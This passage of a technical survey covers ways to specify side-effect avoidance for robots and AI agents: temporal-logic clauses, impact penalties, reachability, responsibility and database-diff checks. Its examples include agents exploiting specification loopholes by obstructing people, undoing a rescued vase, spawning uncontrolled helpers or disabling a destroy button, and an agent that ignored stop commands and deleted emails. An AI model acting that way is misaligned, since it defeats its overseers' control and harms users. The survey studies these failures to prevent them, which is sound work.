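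Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare the problem to a coach who promises a win provided that no player gets injured, and then injures one of his own players. Their formal example has requests *r* and grants *g*:

$$\big(GF\,r \land G(r \rightarrow X(\neg r\; W\; g))\big) \rightarrow G(r \rightarrow X\,g)$$

Here ¬r W g means that no request comes before a grant, and none ever comes if there is no grant. The assumptions are that the environment keeps making requests but never repeats one before a grant. A system that grants nothing satisfies its specification, because the environment then can't meet both assumptions.

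GR(1) tools are stricter and require the system to keep its safety guarantees (those a finite run can violate) for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This rules out the trick above, although Bloem and colleagues show that it still works if the grant has no deadline. In the house example, the stricter reading protects the vase until the first press of the switch.

After that press the robot may smash the vase and never deliver the cup. If the author assumes away all the random flips in the calculation above, the assumption fails on about 86 per cent of runs, and the robot is free from the first flip onwards. It is safer to attach each assumption to the one clause that needs it:

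$$G\big((\neg\mathit{final} \land \neg(\mathit{lamp} \leftrightarrow X\,\mathit{lamp})) \rightarrow \mathit{press}\big)$$

This is a change licence whose event is the resident's press. The clauses on *door* and *vase* still apply whatever she does with the lamp.

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) instead has the system put its guarantees first but also help the environment keep the assumptions. This makes sense when both are components of a larger system. But if the system is a robot and the environment is a resident, the robot could help her keep G ¬press, the assumption that she never presses the switch, by standing in front of the switch so that she can't reach it.

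The licence still has a loophole, because the robot can induce the resident to make a change for it. If it needs light to steer around the vase, it can block the window until she switches on the lamp. The model allows her to leave the lamp off, so the assumption passes the role-swapping test and the lamp counts as her change.

### Clauses on the robot's own actions

The author can instead have the clause apply only when the robot acts. For this the trace has to record actions as well as states. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, add to LTLf a statement do(i, a), which is true when agent i performs action a, and an action *Skip* that changes nothing. With these the clause is

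$$G\Big(\bigvee_{a \neq \mathit{Skip}} do(\mathit{robot}, a) \;\rightarrow\; (\mathit{lamp} \leftrightarrow X\,\mathit{lamp})\Big)$$

Nobody acts at the last step, so the left side of the clause is false there and the clause needs no guard. The shorter condition ¬do(robot, Skip) is true at the last step, so substituting it would bring back the earlier mistake with X.

This clause exempts only changes made while the robot is idle. If the robot acts on 90 of the 100 steps in the calculation, the chance of survival rises only from 0.135 to 0.165. The robot can also satisfy the clause by obstructing people. In the action model of Parker and colleagues, a proposition keeps its value when two simultaneous actions push it in opposite directions. The robot could therefore keep the lamp off by commanding "lamp off" at the moment the resident commands "lamp on".

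A narrower clause forbids only the action that would make the change, as in G ¬do(robot, switch_lamp). Residents can then use the lamp freely. But whoever writes the specification has to know every robot action that can affect each protected proposition, and the clause doesn't cover indirect effects. The robot could start an automatic vacuum cleaner that knocks over the vase while the robot itself does nothing. Naiff and Goel (2023) report in *Low-impact agency* a related loophole in penalties that limit an agent's power: the agent can build a second agent that it doesn't control, and the penalty doesn't count the second agent's actions.

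To cover indirect effects, the specification must define which effects count as the agent's. Parker and colleagues call an agent *actively* responsible for an outcome if its plan guarantees the outcome whatever the other agents do, and the outcome was avoidable. An agent is *passively* responsible if it could have prevented the outcome with everyone else's actions held fixed. Both definitions compare the run with other runs that the model permits, so the specification writer needs a model and can't express them as an LTL formula on one trace.

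Neither definition works for every proposition in the house. The robot is actively responsible for the vase if it takes the straight drive, but not if it starts a vacuum cleaner that might have missed the vase. Passive responsibility covers the vacuum cleaner case, but it also covers the lamp the resident switched on, because the robot could have switched it off again.

Sometimes no one is responsible under either definition. In an example from Parker and colleagues, three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. No single man guaranteed the outcome or could have prevented it by stopping. Parker and colleagues therefore add *contributive* responsibility, which applies to an agent if some group's actions guarantee the outcome only when the agent's actions are included.

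De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, extend the definitions to strategies that react to events. They favour a version of passive responsibility that holds the agent responsible only if another strategy would have avoided the outcome given what the environment actually did, and would do at least as well as the agent's own strategy against every other permitted behaviour of the environment. An agent can always avoid this kind of responsibility by following a best-effort strategy, since one always exists. In their example, a robot looks after a plant that rain may also water. If neither waters it, the robot is responsible for letting the plant die.

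That is a good standard for a plant in the robot's care. But for the outcome "the lamp is on at the end", a best-effort strategy is to switch the lamp off after the resident whenever possible, so the standard brings back the interference. The check also takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case.

### Comparison with doing nothing

Amodei and colleagues suggest a different baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had acted very passively. Parker and colleagues describe a planning technique that can supply it. They duplicate every object, run the two copies of the world side by side, and require everyone except the agent under examination to act identically in both. If the robot always skips in the second copy, and lamp⁰ is the lamp's value there, the clause is

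$$G\big(\mathit{final} \rightarrow (\mathit{lamp} \leftrightarrow \mathit{lamp}^0)\big)$$

When the resident presses the switch, the lamp comes on in both copies, so the robot has no reason to touch it. Random flips cancel in the same way, but only if both copies receive the same flips. If the simulator draws new flips for the second copy, the probability that all 20 propositions agree after 100 steps is 0.027, which is worse than using the starting state as the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this problem by using a perfect model of the environment to compute their agent's penalty.

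Requiring the resident to act identically in both copies also hides the robot's influence on her. If she presses the switch because the robot is blocking the window, she presses it in the second copy too, where the window is clear. Detecting this influence requires a model of how she reacts to the robot.

Even with a perfect model, the robot may undo the benefit of its task. In another simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. Under several penalties that used the inaction baseline, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. A task formula that requires the vase to be off the belt at the end doesn't solve this, because the robot can match the baseline by smashing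 the vase on the floor.

At each step, the *stepwise* inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. In the simulation, this baseline removed the incentive to put the vase back. But it can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the damage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate further inaction from both the actual state and the baseline state, and compare the resulting futures.

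*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, after which the wind may knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Shutting the door afterward doesn't remove the penalty, so the robot has no further reason to shut it. Lindner and colleagues wanted a baseline that lets an agent undo effects that were only instrumental to the task, but not the task's consequences, and they considered the problem unsolved.

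Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Amodei and colleagues mention an agent that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if inaction at any moment would crash a car on a winding road, a stepwise penalty wouldn't count coffee spilled in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A known safe routine, such as following the road or putting the box down, is a better baseline, but somebody has to write one for each kind of task.

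An author doesn't have to use the same baseline for every proposition. If only the robot uses the study door, a restoration clause to its starting value gives the robot the right reason to shut it. The lamp needs the comparison with lamp⁰, since neither value is better in itself. For the vase the author knows which value is worse, so a one-sided clause is enough:

$$G(\mathit{vase}^0 \rightarrow \mathit{vase})$$

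The clause requires the vase to be whole whenever it would have been whole without the robot. If a resident breaks it for reasons unrelated to the robot, the clause still holds. The clause also gives a robot that rescues the vase from a conveyor belt no reason to put it back.

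## Requiring that other goals stay reachable

The clauses so far compare values, such as the vase with its state at the start, or the lamp with its copy in a house where the robot does nothing. A reachability clause requires only that somebody could still bring about a goal g, whether or not anyone ever does. In CTL it is

$$AG\,EF\,g$$

From every state the agent may enter, some future leads to a state where g is true. Zhang and Ding use definitions in which a future includes the present, so EF g is also true wherever g is already true.

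In a house where nobody can mend the vase, plan A violates AG EF vase and the other three plans satisfy it. All four plans satisfy AG EF ¬door, even plan B, which leaves the door open, because one push would close it. If the door jams open once it is opened, every delivery violates AG EF ¬door, because the study has no other entrance.

The clause AG EF vase forbids permanent loss but allows damage that can still be repaired. If there is a tube of glue in the kitchen cupboard, plan A satisfies the clause. The pieces can lie on the hall floor for years, as long as someone could still glue them together. But the robot may not throw the glue away while the vase is in pieces, because the vase could then never be repaired. The specification needs no separate clause about glue, although the model must include it.

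If the vase is already broken when the robot arrives and cannot be repaired, AG EF vase is false at the first step, so no plan satisfies it. To reuse the clause in other houses, an author can write EF g → AG EF g, which protects a goal g only if it was reachable at the start.

### Why LTL cannot express it

No LTL formula can express this requirement, as the earlier example of the house with the jamming door showed. A two-state system is enough to prove it.

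In state 1 the door is open, and the robot can either stay there or move to state 2, where the door is shut and stays shut. AG EF ¬door holds. Deleting the move from state 1 to state 2 makes that formula false, but the deletion only removes traces, so every LTL formula that was true on every original trace stays true.

*Model checking* (2019) treats this as a well-known result. *CTL\* Synthesis via LTL Synthesis* (Bloem, Schewe and Khalimov, 2017) names *resettability* (AG EF reset) as one of the important properties that LTL can't express.

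The proof implies that an engineer who later restricts the robot, for example by forbidding it to push doors, does not need to recheck the LTL formulas that held before. But a reachability clause may have become false, so the engineer needs to check it again after every restriction, including those added for safety.

Deleting A and E from the clause gives the LTL formula GF ¬door, which is stronger because it requires the door to be shut again and again. Both properties have names in supervisory control, the engineering theory of making a system safe by forbidding some of its moves. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) explains that a *non-blocking* system can always reach one of a set of marked states, while a *live* system will return to one infinitely often. A house whose study door stays open all year can therefore be non-blocking but not live.

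### The fixed-policy mistake

Running a model checker on a policy's behaviour gives the wrong answer for a reachability clause. A fixed deterministic policy in a deterministic world produces exactly one run. Each state in that run has only one possible future, so EF g is equivalent to F g. The check then becomes GF ¬door, which plan B fails because the robot stops with the door open.

The result is worse when g is something nobody wants to happen. Suppose a specification includes AG EF alarm so that the smoke alarm can always sound. On a single run, the clause is true only if the alarm sounds repeatedly, so a planner searching for a policy that satisfies it will find one that sets the alarm off. Similarly, if g is "the robot is off", the robot must switch itself off to satisfy a clause meant to keep the off-switch working.

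Checking the formula on the whole model is no better. AG then covers everything the robot could do, including the straight drive, so AG EF vase is false whichever plan is chosen. Instead, AG should cover only the states that the plan passes through, while EF should cover everything the model still permits from each of those states.

An author can get this by labelling states. A program starts with the states where g is true, adds every state with a move into that set, and repeats until it finds nothing to add. It then marks the whole set with a new proposition. With *can_vase* for "a whole vase is reachable" and *can_shut* for "a shut door is reachable", the specification becomes

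$$F\,\mathit{cup} \land G\,\mathit{can\_vase} \land G\,\mathit{can\_shut}$$

CTL model checkers work in much the same way, labeling each state with whether each part of a formula that starts with A or E is true there. The specification above is in LTL, but it doesn't contradict the proof, because the labels come from the model. In the two-state system, deleting the move to state 2 also removes the label *can_shut* from state 1.

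Once the program has computed the labels, they take little computation to use. G can_vase fits the GR(1) pattern and needs no memory. On a finite run, testing the last state is enough. If g is reachable from there, it was reachable at every earlier step, by following the rest of the run and continuing to g.

The backward search should skip moves that other clauses forbid. If the glue is in the garage and the robot may not enter the garage, the robot can't mend the vase, even if it could in the unrestricted model.

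Reactive synthesis, where a tool builds a controller that responds to inputs, is a partial exception to all this. The controller is fixed, but its inputs vary, so the futures still branch, and EF g means that some sequence of inputs leads to g. Bloem, Schewe and Khalimov turn such requirements into LTL by giving the controller extra outputs that describe the route. At each step these outputs indicate which input comes next on the way to g. Let *follow* be true when the actual input matches that advice. The added requirement is then roughly

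$$G\,(G\,\mathit{follow} \rightarrow F\,g)$$

Since the inputs are free, it is always possible to follow the advice, so g is always reachable. The translation can make the formula exponentially longer and the controller bigger, but the worst-case complexity of synthesis stays the same. In the paper's experiments, the translation beat a specialised tool when only a few parts of the specification needed translating. It is not well suited to proving that a specification is impossible.

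In the house example, the meaning of AG EF ¬door depends on which events are inputs in the model. If the only inputs are delivery orders, the formula means that some series of orders can always make the robot shut the door. A resident's ability to shut it by hand counts only if the model includes that action.

### Which goals to protect

With n propositions there are up to 2ⁿ states, and any of them could be someone's next goal. Requiring each state to stay reachable takes one clause per state, which is up to 1,048,576 clauses for 20 propositions. A goal can also be a set of states, such as all those in which the door is shut, and there are far more sets than states.

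An author who wants every initially reachable state to stay reachable needs only the clause AG EF *start*, where *start* is true only in the starting state. If the robot can always get back to the start, it can go on from there to any state that was reachable at the outset. The starting state is itself one of those states, so this clause is equivalent to the million separate ones.

A task with an irreversible result violates this clause as soon as it succeeds. Once the robot has made an omelette, it cannot restore the original dozen eggs, so no plan satisfies the specification. The clause is also violated when any proposition in the vocabulary changes and cannot change back. The memory propositions that LTLMoP creates are of this kind, since they stay true once an event has made them true. If the vocabulary includes one, AG EF start forbids the robot to let the event happen.

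Software agents often face this problem. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examines 177,000 tools that AI agents can call, attributes a series of incidents to tools for irreversible actions such as sending emails, executing code and modifying databases. An agent that has to send an invoice can't unsend it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a loss that the clause ought to prevent. An OpenClaw agent began mass-deleting the inbox of an alignment director at Meta, and the stop commands she sent from her phone didn't halt it. By the time she reached her computer, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. AG EF start rules out both sending the invoice and deleting the emails, so it doesn't help an author who wants to allow only the invoice.

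A compromise is to leave out of *start* whatever the task has to change:

$$AG\,EF\,(\neg\mathit{door} \land \neg\mathit{lamp} \land \mathit{vase})$$

The conjunction of goals belongs inside a single EF. Suppose the robot has broken both the vase and a lampshade, and the tube holds enough glue for one repair. Separate EF clauses for the vase and the lampshade are both true, because either could be mended, whereas a single EF over the conjunction is false because there isn't enough glue to mend both. Both versions accept plan C, since no proposition describes the scratched floor.

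Klassen and colleagues instead use a list of weighted goals, each paired with an agent who might pursue it and could have achieved it at the start. A plan's score is the total weight of the goals that their agents can no longer achieve once the plan has ended, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest score. If each weight is the probability that the paired agent will act next and pursue that goal, the lowest-scoring plan gives the best chance that the next agent can still achieve its goal. The weights can also represent importance, which protects options that people value but will probably never use.

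In the main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches. Animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals and scores 3. The truck can clean as many as three cells, and a plan that uses this ability scores 1. Three hard reachability clauses would reject both plans without distinguishing between them.

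EF also accepts any route to a goal. After the truck has cleaned up, the raccoon can still reach the fountain, but not along the path it had planned. Klassen and colleagues therefore define a stricter test, in which the other agent must still reach its goal by following its existing policy. Under this test the cleaning plan scores 2. The test amounts to evaluating F g on one fixed policy. Doing so was a mistake for the robot's own behaviour, but it is right for a resident's habits. Someone who walks to the bathroom in the dark every night needs her usual path clear, even if she could still get there through the garden.

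### Whose ability counts

Suppose a tall robot tidies a drinking glass onto a high shelf. If *glass* means "the glass is on the table", AG EF *glass* is still true because the robot could fetch the glass, even though the resident can't reach the shelf.

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) extends CTL to several agents and lets a formula specify whose ability matters. The formula ⟨⟨resident⟩⟩F g is true if the resident has a strategy that brings about g whatever everyone else does. The clause AG ⟨⟨resident⟩⟩F glass rules out the high shelf.

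"Whatever everyone else does" includes anything the robot might do. If the robot can stand in the study doorway, it could keep the resident out forever, so ⟨⟨resident⟩⟩F in_study is false whenever she is outside the study, including at the start, even if this robot would never block her. Naming both agents, as in ⟨⟨resident, robot⟩⟩, is too permissive because it counts goals that she can reach only with the robot's help, so the high shelf is allowed again.

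Klassen and colleagues' definition falls between these two. A goal is achievable by an agent if some sequence of that agent's own actions reaches it while nobody else acts. A robot that ends its run parked in the doorway has therefore made a goal unachievable for the resident, but a robot that merely could park there has not. This definition is usually the sensible choice for runs that end. However, testing only the last state is no longer enough, because a robot that blocks the doorway for an hour and then leaves would pass that test even though the resident spent the hour outside.

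Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, suggest another way around the doorway problem. In their model, a person plans as if the robot will take the worst action it hasn't committed to avoiding. They admit that this assumption isn't realistic, but chose it because it gives the robot a reason to make commitments. A specification writer can borrow the idea by adding a clause that forbids the robot to stand in the doorway, removing that move from the model, and evaluating ⟨⟨resident⟩⟩F in_study on the reduced model.

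An agent can have a strategy without knowing what it is. A resident can dial any six digits on a safe, so in standard ATL she has a strategy for opening it, which is to dial the correct code. The clause therefore remains true even if the robot changes the code and tells nobody.

### How likely the route has to be

One random guess opens the safe with a probability of one in a million, and that is enough for EF. Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) replaces E with a threshold:

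$$P_{\geq 0.9}\,[F\,g]$$

This requires g to occur with at least 90 per cent probability. PCTL formulas apply to Markov chains, which are models with probabilities but no choices. Someone therefore has to fix how everybody behaves before a tool can evaluate the formula, and this can bring back the fixed-policy mistake. If the robot's own policy is fixed by the author, a threshold on *alarm* requires the robot to set off the alarm in at least nine runs out of ten. For a model that still contains choices, the right quantity is the highest probability that any policy could achieve from the current state.

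That highest probability again assumes someone who dials the correct code. To capture what the resident doesn't know, the author has to add a model of her behaviour to the system, such as random guessing. The author also has to set a deadline, because with unlimited time the resident eventually opens the safe with probability 1, which makes P≥0.9[F open] true. Within 100 guesses her chance is only about one in 10,000, so P≥0.9[F≤100 open] is false.

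A goal that is reachable when a run ends can also become unreachable later. Suppose an agent moves a folder of emails to a bin that empties itself after 30 days. When the run ends, the emails are still recoverable, so the AG EF requirement is satisfied. But if the owner is away for five weeks, the emails will be gone when she returns. The loss appears only in a model that covers those weeks and includes her absence.

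A smaller problem is that a fixed threshold can be too lenient or too strict. If a clause requires that somebody keep at least a 90 per cent chance of reaching their goal, a robot that lowers the chance from 99 to 90 per cent still satisfies it. But if the chance was initially 85 per cent, no plan satisfies the clause. Setting the threshold slightly below the initial chance avoids both problems.

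### Penalties for lost options

Reinforcement learning versions of this idea mostly use penalties, because a learning agent often has no model to search. *Relative reachability*, from Krakovna and colleagues, penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach than they would be under the baseline. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli published in 2020, replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. The *future-task* approach, also from 2020, adds a reward for remaining able to do possible later tasks. For agents without a model, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites 2021 work on learning reversibility from the order of observations. For example, if whole vases always come before broken ones in the data, breaking a vase is probably irreversible.

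Attainable utility preservation has had the most influence on recent work. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, state it for N auxiliary rewards. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most that the agent could still earn on auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and let $a_0$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

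Suppose the two auxiliary rewards are for a whole vase and a shut door, and each is worth 10 if the agent does nothing. If driving through the vase cuts the first to 2, the penalty is (8/20)λ, or 0.4λ. If opening the door cuts the second to 9, because shutting it takes a step, the penalty is 0.05λ. A reachability clause would allow the agent to open the door without penalty but forbid it to break the vase, whatever the reward.

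The formula also penalizes gains, since it takes absolute values. Overman and Bayati write that this helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. Only losses violate AG EF g, so a robot may collect any number of keys and passwords. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) likewise penalizes only harmful effects. It estimates these from the values of states in imagined situations and compares them with the stepwise inaction baseline.

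#### People's options instead of the agent's

Work from 2026 repeatedly criticizes these methods for protecting the wrong options, as in the high-shelf example. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that both attainable utility preservation and the future-task approach preserve what the agent itself can do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make the same objection to relative reachability.

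Heitzig and Potham measure what people can do. A goal g is a set of states, and a person's ability to attain it from a state s outside g is

$$C_g(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[C_g(s')]$$

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount slightly below 1. $C_g$ is 1 once g is attained and 0 if the world ends without it. The expectation uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, so it covers the question of likelihood and, through the discount, the question of deadlines. With γ = 0.99, a door that the resident can shut in one step scores 0.99, and the safe with the unknown code scores about 0.0001.

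A person's power is then the base-2 logarithm of the sum of $C_g^\zeta$ over all possible goals, and the paper argues for ζ = 2. With this value, someone who can choose with certainty between two outcomes has one bit of power, while someone with four goals, each attainable half the time, has zero bits, because log₂(4 × (½)²) = log₂ 1 = 0. Squaring therefore favours a few reliable options over many unreliable ones, a distinction that EF can't make.

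One of their results concerns irreversible actions. A person wants the robot to do either A or B, and gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. The robot can require her to confirm the order any number of times, and starts again if the answers disagree. With γ = 0.99, her ability to get what she wants is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.964, but asking for two lowers it to 0.958 because of the delay, so the robot asks once and then obeys. A reachability clause, by contrast, either forbids an irreversible action or permits it without confirmation.

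In another, less comfortable result, the robot controls whether a person can use a pause button and a destroy button. In most cases it leaves the pause button working, unless she is likely to use the buttons often or depends heavily on its help. It usually disables the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently end the robot's help. Her possible goals include being able to destroy the robot, but the other goals outweigh it. A specification author who wants people to keep that ability should give it its own clause rather than rely on a sum over all goals.

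These are proofs about toy models with one person, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach. They also mention using their measure as a constraint, so that people's power never falls below its starting level, but warn that this may leave the robot with no permissible policy. AG EF start can also rule out every policy.

#### Keeping the off-switch reachable

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, singles out the off-switch. The agent's objective has five separate terms, with task reward ranked below deference to people, switch access, truthfulness and a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that can't observe the full state. The weights ensure that no gain on the task can compensate for losing access to the switch, so switch access works much like a hard clause.

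The switch term compares the agent's estimate of whether the switch works before and after an action, and penalizes any difference. Repairing a broken switch therefore lowers the score just as breaking a working one does, whereas AG EF off would not penalize the repair. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary tampered-with agent will ever violate the safety conditions, although checking a fixed number of steps is feasible. The backward search for reachability labels avoids this limit because it works on a finite model, but its answer holds only if the real agent stays within that model.

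#### Choosing the size of the penalty

Overman and Bayati list three weaknesses of attainable utility preservation: the agent has to compute the best achievable value for every auxiliary reward, nobody has a principled way to choose λ, and the method guarantees nothing about how often violations occur. They replace the auxiliary values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models, and adjust λ after every step:

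$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss just observed, between 0 and 1, α is the loss rate the user will accept, and η sets the adjustment size. If α is 0.05, a full loss raises λ by 0.95η and a step with no loss lowers it by 0.05η, so λ stays level on average when one step in 20 has a full loss. They prove that, under certain conditions, the long-run loss rate settles at or below α, and in their tests the observed rates came close to the targets.

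This suits frequent, minor violations, which an agent can learn from. It is a poor substitute for AG EF vase because λ rises only after a loss, when the hall's only vase is already gone.

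## What experiments and full-state checks have measured

Worked examples like the house can show whether a rule permits a certain plan, but not how often this matters or how much planning time the rule adds. In 2022, Klassen and colleagues tried to measure both on a few small planning problems. Newer evidence comes from tests of language-model agents, in which a program often compares an application's whole database before and after each run.

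### Changed facts, blocked goals and disrupted policies

Klassen and colleagues count side effects in three groups. *Fluent side effects* are changed facts, *goal side effects* are goals that the plan prevents another agent from reaching, and *policy side effects* are policies that reached their goals before the plan disrupted them.

A plan that blocks a goal disrupts every policy that used to reach it. A plan can also disrupt a policy without blocking the goal, or change a fact without doing either. Suppose a resident fetches books from the study by opening the door and walking in. If the robot leaves the door open, one fact has changed, but she can skip the first step and walk in.

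To allow for this, the program works backwards through her plan. It computes what must be true for the last step to succeed, then for the last two steps, and so on. Her policy is intact if the state the robot leaves behind meets any of these conditions. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)* (Klassen and McIlraith, 2021) had used a stricter test, in which the other agent had to carry out its original plan from the first step. If the model allows "open the door" only when the door is shut, a robot that leaves the door open fails that test.

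### Charging for side effects after the goal

Klassen and colleagues didn't write a new planner. They rewrote each planning problem so that an existing cost-minimising planner would find the plan with the fewest side effects. For changed facts, a plan in the rewritten problem has four parts:

1. The robot takes its ordinary actions, at no cost, until the goal is true.
2. The planner adds an action called *end*, which requires the goal to be true and disables all the ordinary actions.
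3. For each proposition outside the goal, the planner adds one of two checking actions. One requires the proposition to have its starting value and costs nothing. The other requires it to have changed and costs 1.
4. The plan is complete once it contains a check for every such proposition.

In the house example, plan A has a penalty of 2, plan B has a penalty of 1, and plans C and D have none. The method therefore implements minimal change by counting, and it depends on the encoding for the same reasons.

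Ordinary actions carry no penalty, so the planner may return a needlessly long plan, such as one in which the robot wanders round the kitchen before fetching the cup. A small penalty per step, as described earlier, would prevent this. Twenty checks can be done in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, all with the same result, so Klassen and colleagues fix one order in advance for speed.

Blocked goals are harder to count because the planner must determine what the other agents could still do. Once the robot has reached its goal, a *clone* action saves the value of every proposition. A *reset* action then hands control to another agent, which can try to reach one of its goals using its own actions. The planner records success with no penalty, or failure with a penalty equal to the goal's weight. It restores the saved state before the next attempt, so the beaver's trip to the tree can't help or hinder the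 raccoon.

Klassen and McIlraith's earlier version kept a separate copy of the world for each goal. For a world with 20 propositions and four goals, that requires 100 propositions in total, while saving and restoring a single copy requires 40, plus a few for bookkeeping.

The planner can record a failure even when the other agent could have succeeded. Only the search for the lowest cost rules this out, so stopping the planner early can make a plan appear to block more goals than it does. The checks on changed facts don't have this problem, because the planner can add the cost of a change only if the change happened.

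### Ten small problems

One test problem was the wildlife example with the oil-leaking truck, and the others came from three domains used in planning competitions. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues divide each domain among several agents. In *zenotravel* the agents are aircraft that carry passengers, and in *storage* they are hoists that move crates into depots. In *floortile* they are robots that paint floor tiles and can't stand on a tile once it is painted.

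There were ten distinct problems. The table shows the four in which any of the methods blocked a goal, and combines the other six.

| Problem | Changed facts: ordinary plan | Changed facts: plan with fewest changes | Blocked goals: ordinary plan | Blocked goals: plan with fewest changes | Blocked goals: plan with fewest blocked goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 17 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Floortile-a | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
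| Floortile-c | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage-c | 14 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Other six together | 35 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten | 77 | 50 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Klassen and colleagues prove that each rewritten problem yields a plan with the lowest possible score on its own measure, so it was certain in advance that the number of changed facts would not go up. The more informative comparison is what happens to blocked goals when the planner minimises changed facts instead.

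In the wildlife problem, minimising changed facts doesn't help the animals. Every cleaned cell reduces the count by the same amount, so the objective doesn't prioritise the cells that animals need to cross. Even planning for the animals' goals leaves one goal blocked, because keeping all three achievable would take four cleaned cells and the truck can clean only three.

Floortile-a is worse, because the plan with fewer changes blocks a goal that the ordinary plan leaves achievable. This could happen if a robot changes fewer facts by returning to its starting tile but then stands in another robot's way. The Floortile-a result alone refutes the assumption that fewer changes always leave other agents at least as well off.

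The results for policies are similar. Across the ten problems, Klassen and colleagues listed 52 policies that other agents might follow. Ordinary plans disrupted 40 of them, plans that changed the fewest facts disrupted 33, and plans that protected policies directly disrupted 11. In the wildlife problem, the truck can disrupt only one policy by cleaning the beaver's routes to both the tree and the wood, which leaves the raccoon unable to reach the fountain.

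#### Planning time

Ordinary planning took half a second or less on every problem. Minimising disrupted policies took 5 to 10 seconds, minimising changed facts took 6 to 20, and minimising blocked goals took 14 to 97. Rewriting the problem took up to another 18 seconds.

Adding objects unrelated to the task made minimisation much slower. Klassen and colleagues made two larger versions of storage-c, one with two copies of every object except the agents and one with three. The ordinary planner still needed 0.4 seconds. The total time to minimise changed facts rose from 8 seconds to 54 with two copies and 213 with three, and the time to minimise blocked goals rose from 17 seconds to 31 and 102.

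Some of that growth comes from the implementation, which lists every possible action on every object before it rewrites the problem. Klassen and colleagues expect a better implementation could avoid this. But a rule about changed facts also needs a check for every extra crate, even if no hoist goes near it. The times for changed facts and blocked goals aren't strictly comparable, since the clone and reset actions required a different planner.

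#### What ten problems can show

The experiment shows that the methods work on small problems and that the three measures can disagree, but it gives little evidence of how often they disagree elsewhere. Klassen and colleagues chose domains in which agents could interfere with one another, yet in seven of the ten problems the ordinary plan blocked no goals, so there was nothing to improve. They write that it is difficult to draw conclusions about the number of side effects, and that the modest benefit of minimising changed facts may be anecdotal.

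The published table also omits how many facts change under the plans that protect goals or policies. A planner might keep every listed goal achievable and still leave the depot disordered.

Klassen and colleagues name other limits besides the assumption that nobody else acts during the run. The method considers only the goal that someone pursues immediately afterwards, and they add in their conference slides that it ignores how the other agents might affect each other. The method also needs propositions that can express the damage, such as whether a vase is broken. In their ethics statement, they warn that a robot protecting a list of goals might disrupt the environment further and so block goals that aren't on the list.

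### Comparing the whole database

A program that checks a finished run can cover far more facts than the planners above, because it only has to compare two known states rather than search among possible runs. This is useful for language-model agents, which often work in software that already stores its state in a database.

AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, is an early example. According to *ProST* (2025), it contains simplified versions of nine applications, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify, and 750 tasks that take an average of 9.8 calls to the applications' interfaces. The agent writes code to make these calls. After the run, a program tests the final database against handwritten assertions. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) describes these assertions as unit tests over database changes. They also cover unexpected changes,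 or *collateral damage*. If an agent asked to pay a roommate also deletes an email, these tests can fail the run even though it made the payment.

A check that rejects every unexpected change amounts to a restoration clause on every stored field, except where the task is supposed to change it. Nobody has to predict which emails might be wrongly changed, because the database already lists them all.

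*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) states such a rule for copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Its program compares the database before and after the run and lists every record the agent added, deleted or modified. The agent passes only if every change either matches one of the task's assertions or affects only fields the task's author chose to ignore, such as the time of the last update.

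An assertion also specifies how many matching changes to expect, so permission to create one calendar event doesn't cover three. The omelette example needed the same kind of limit on eggs. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the database that nobody else is using, so the starting state is a reasonable baseline. In a live company calendar, a colleague's new meeting would count against the agent.

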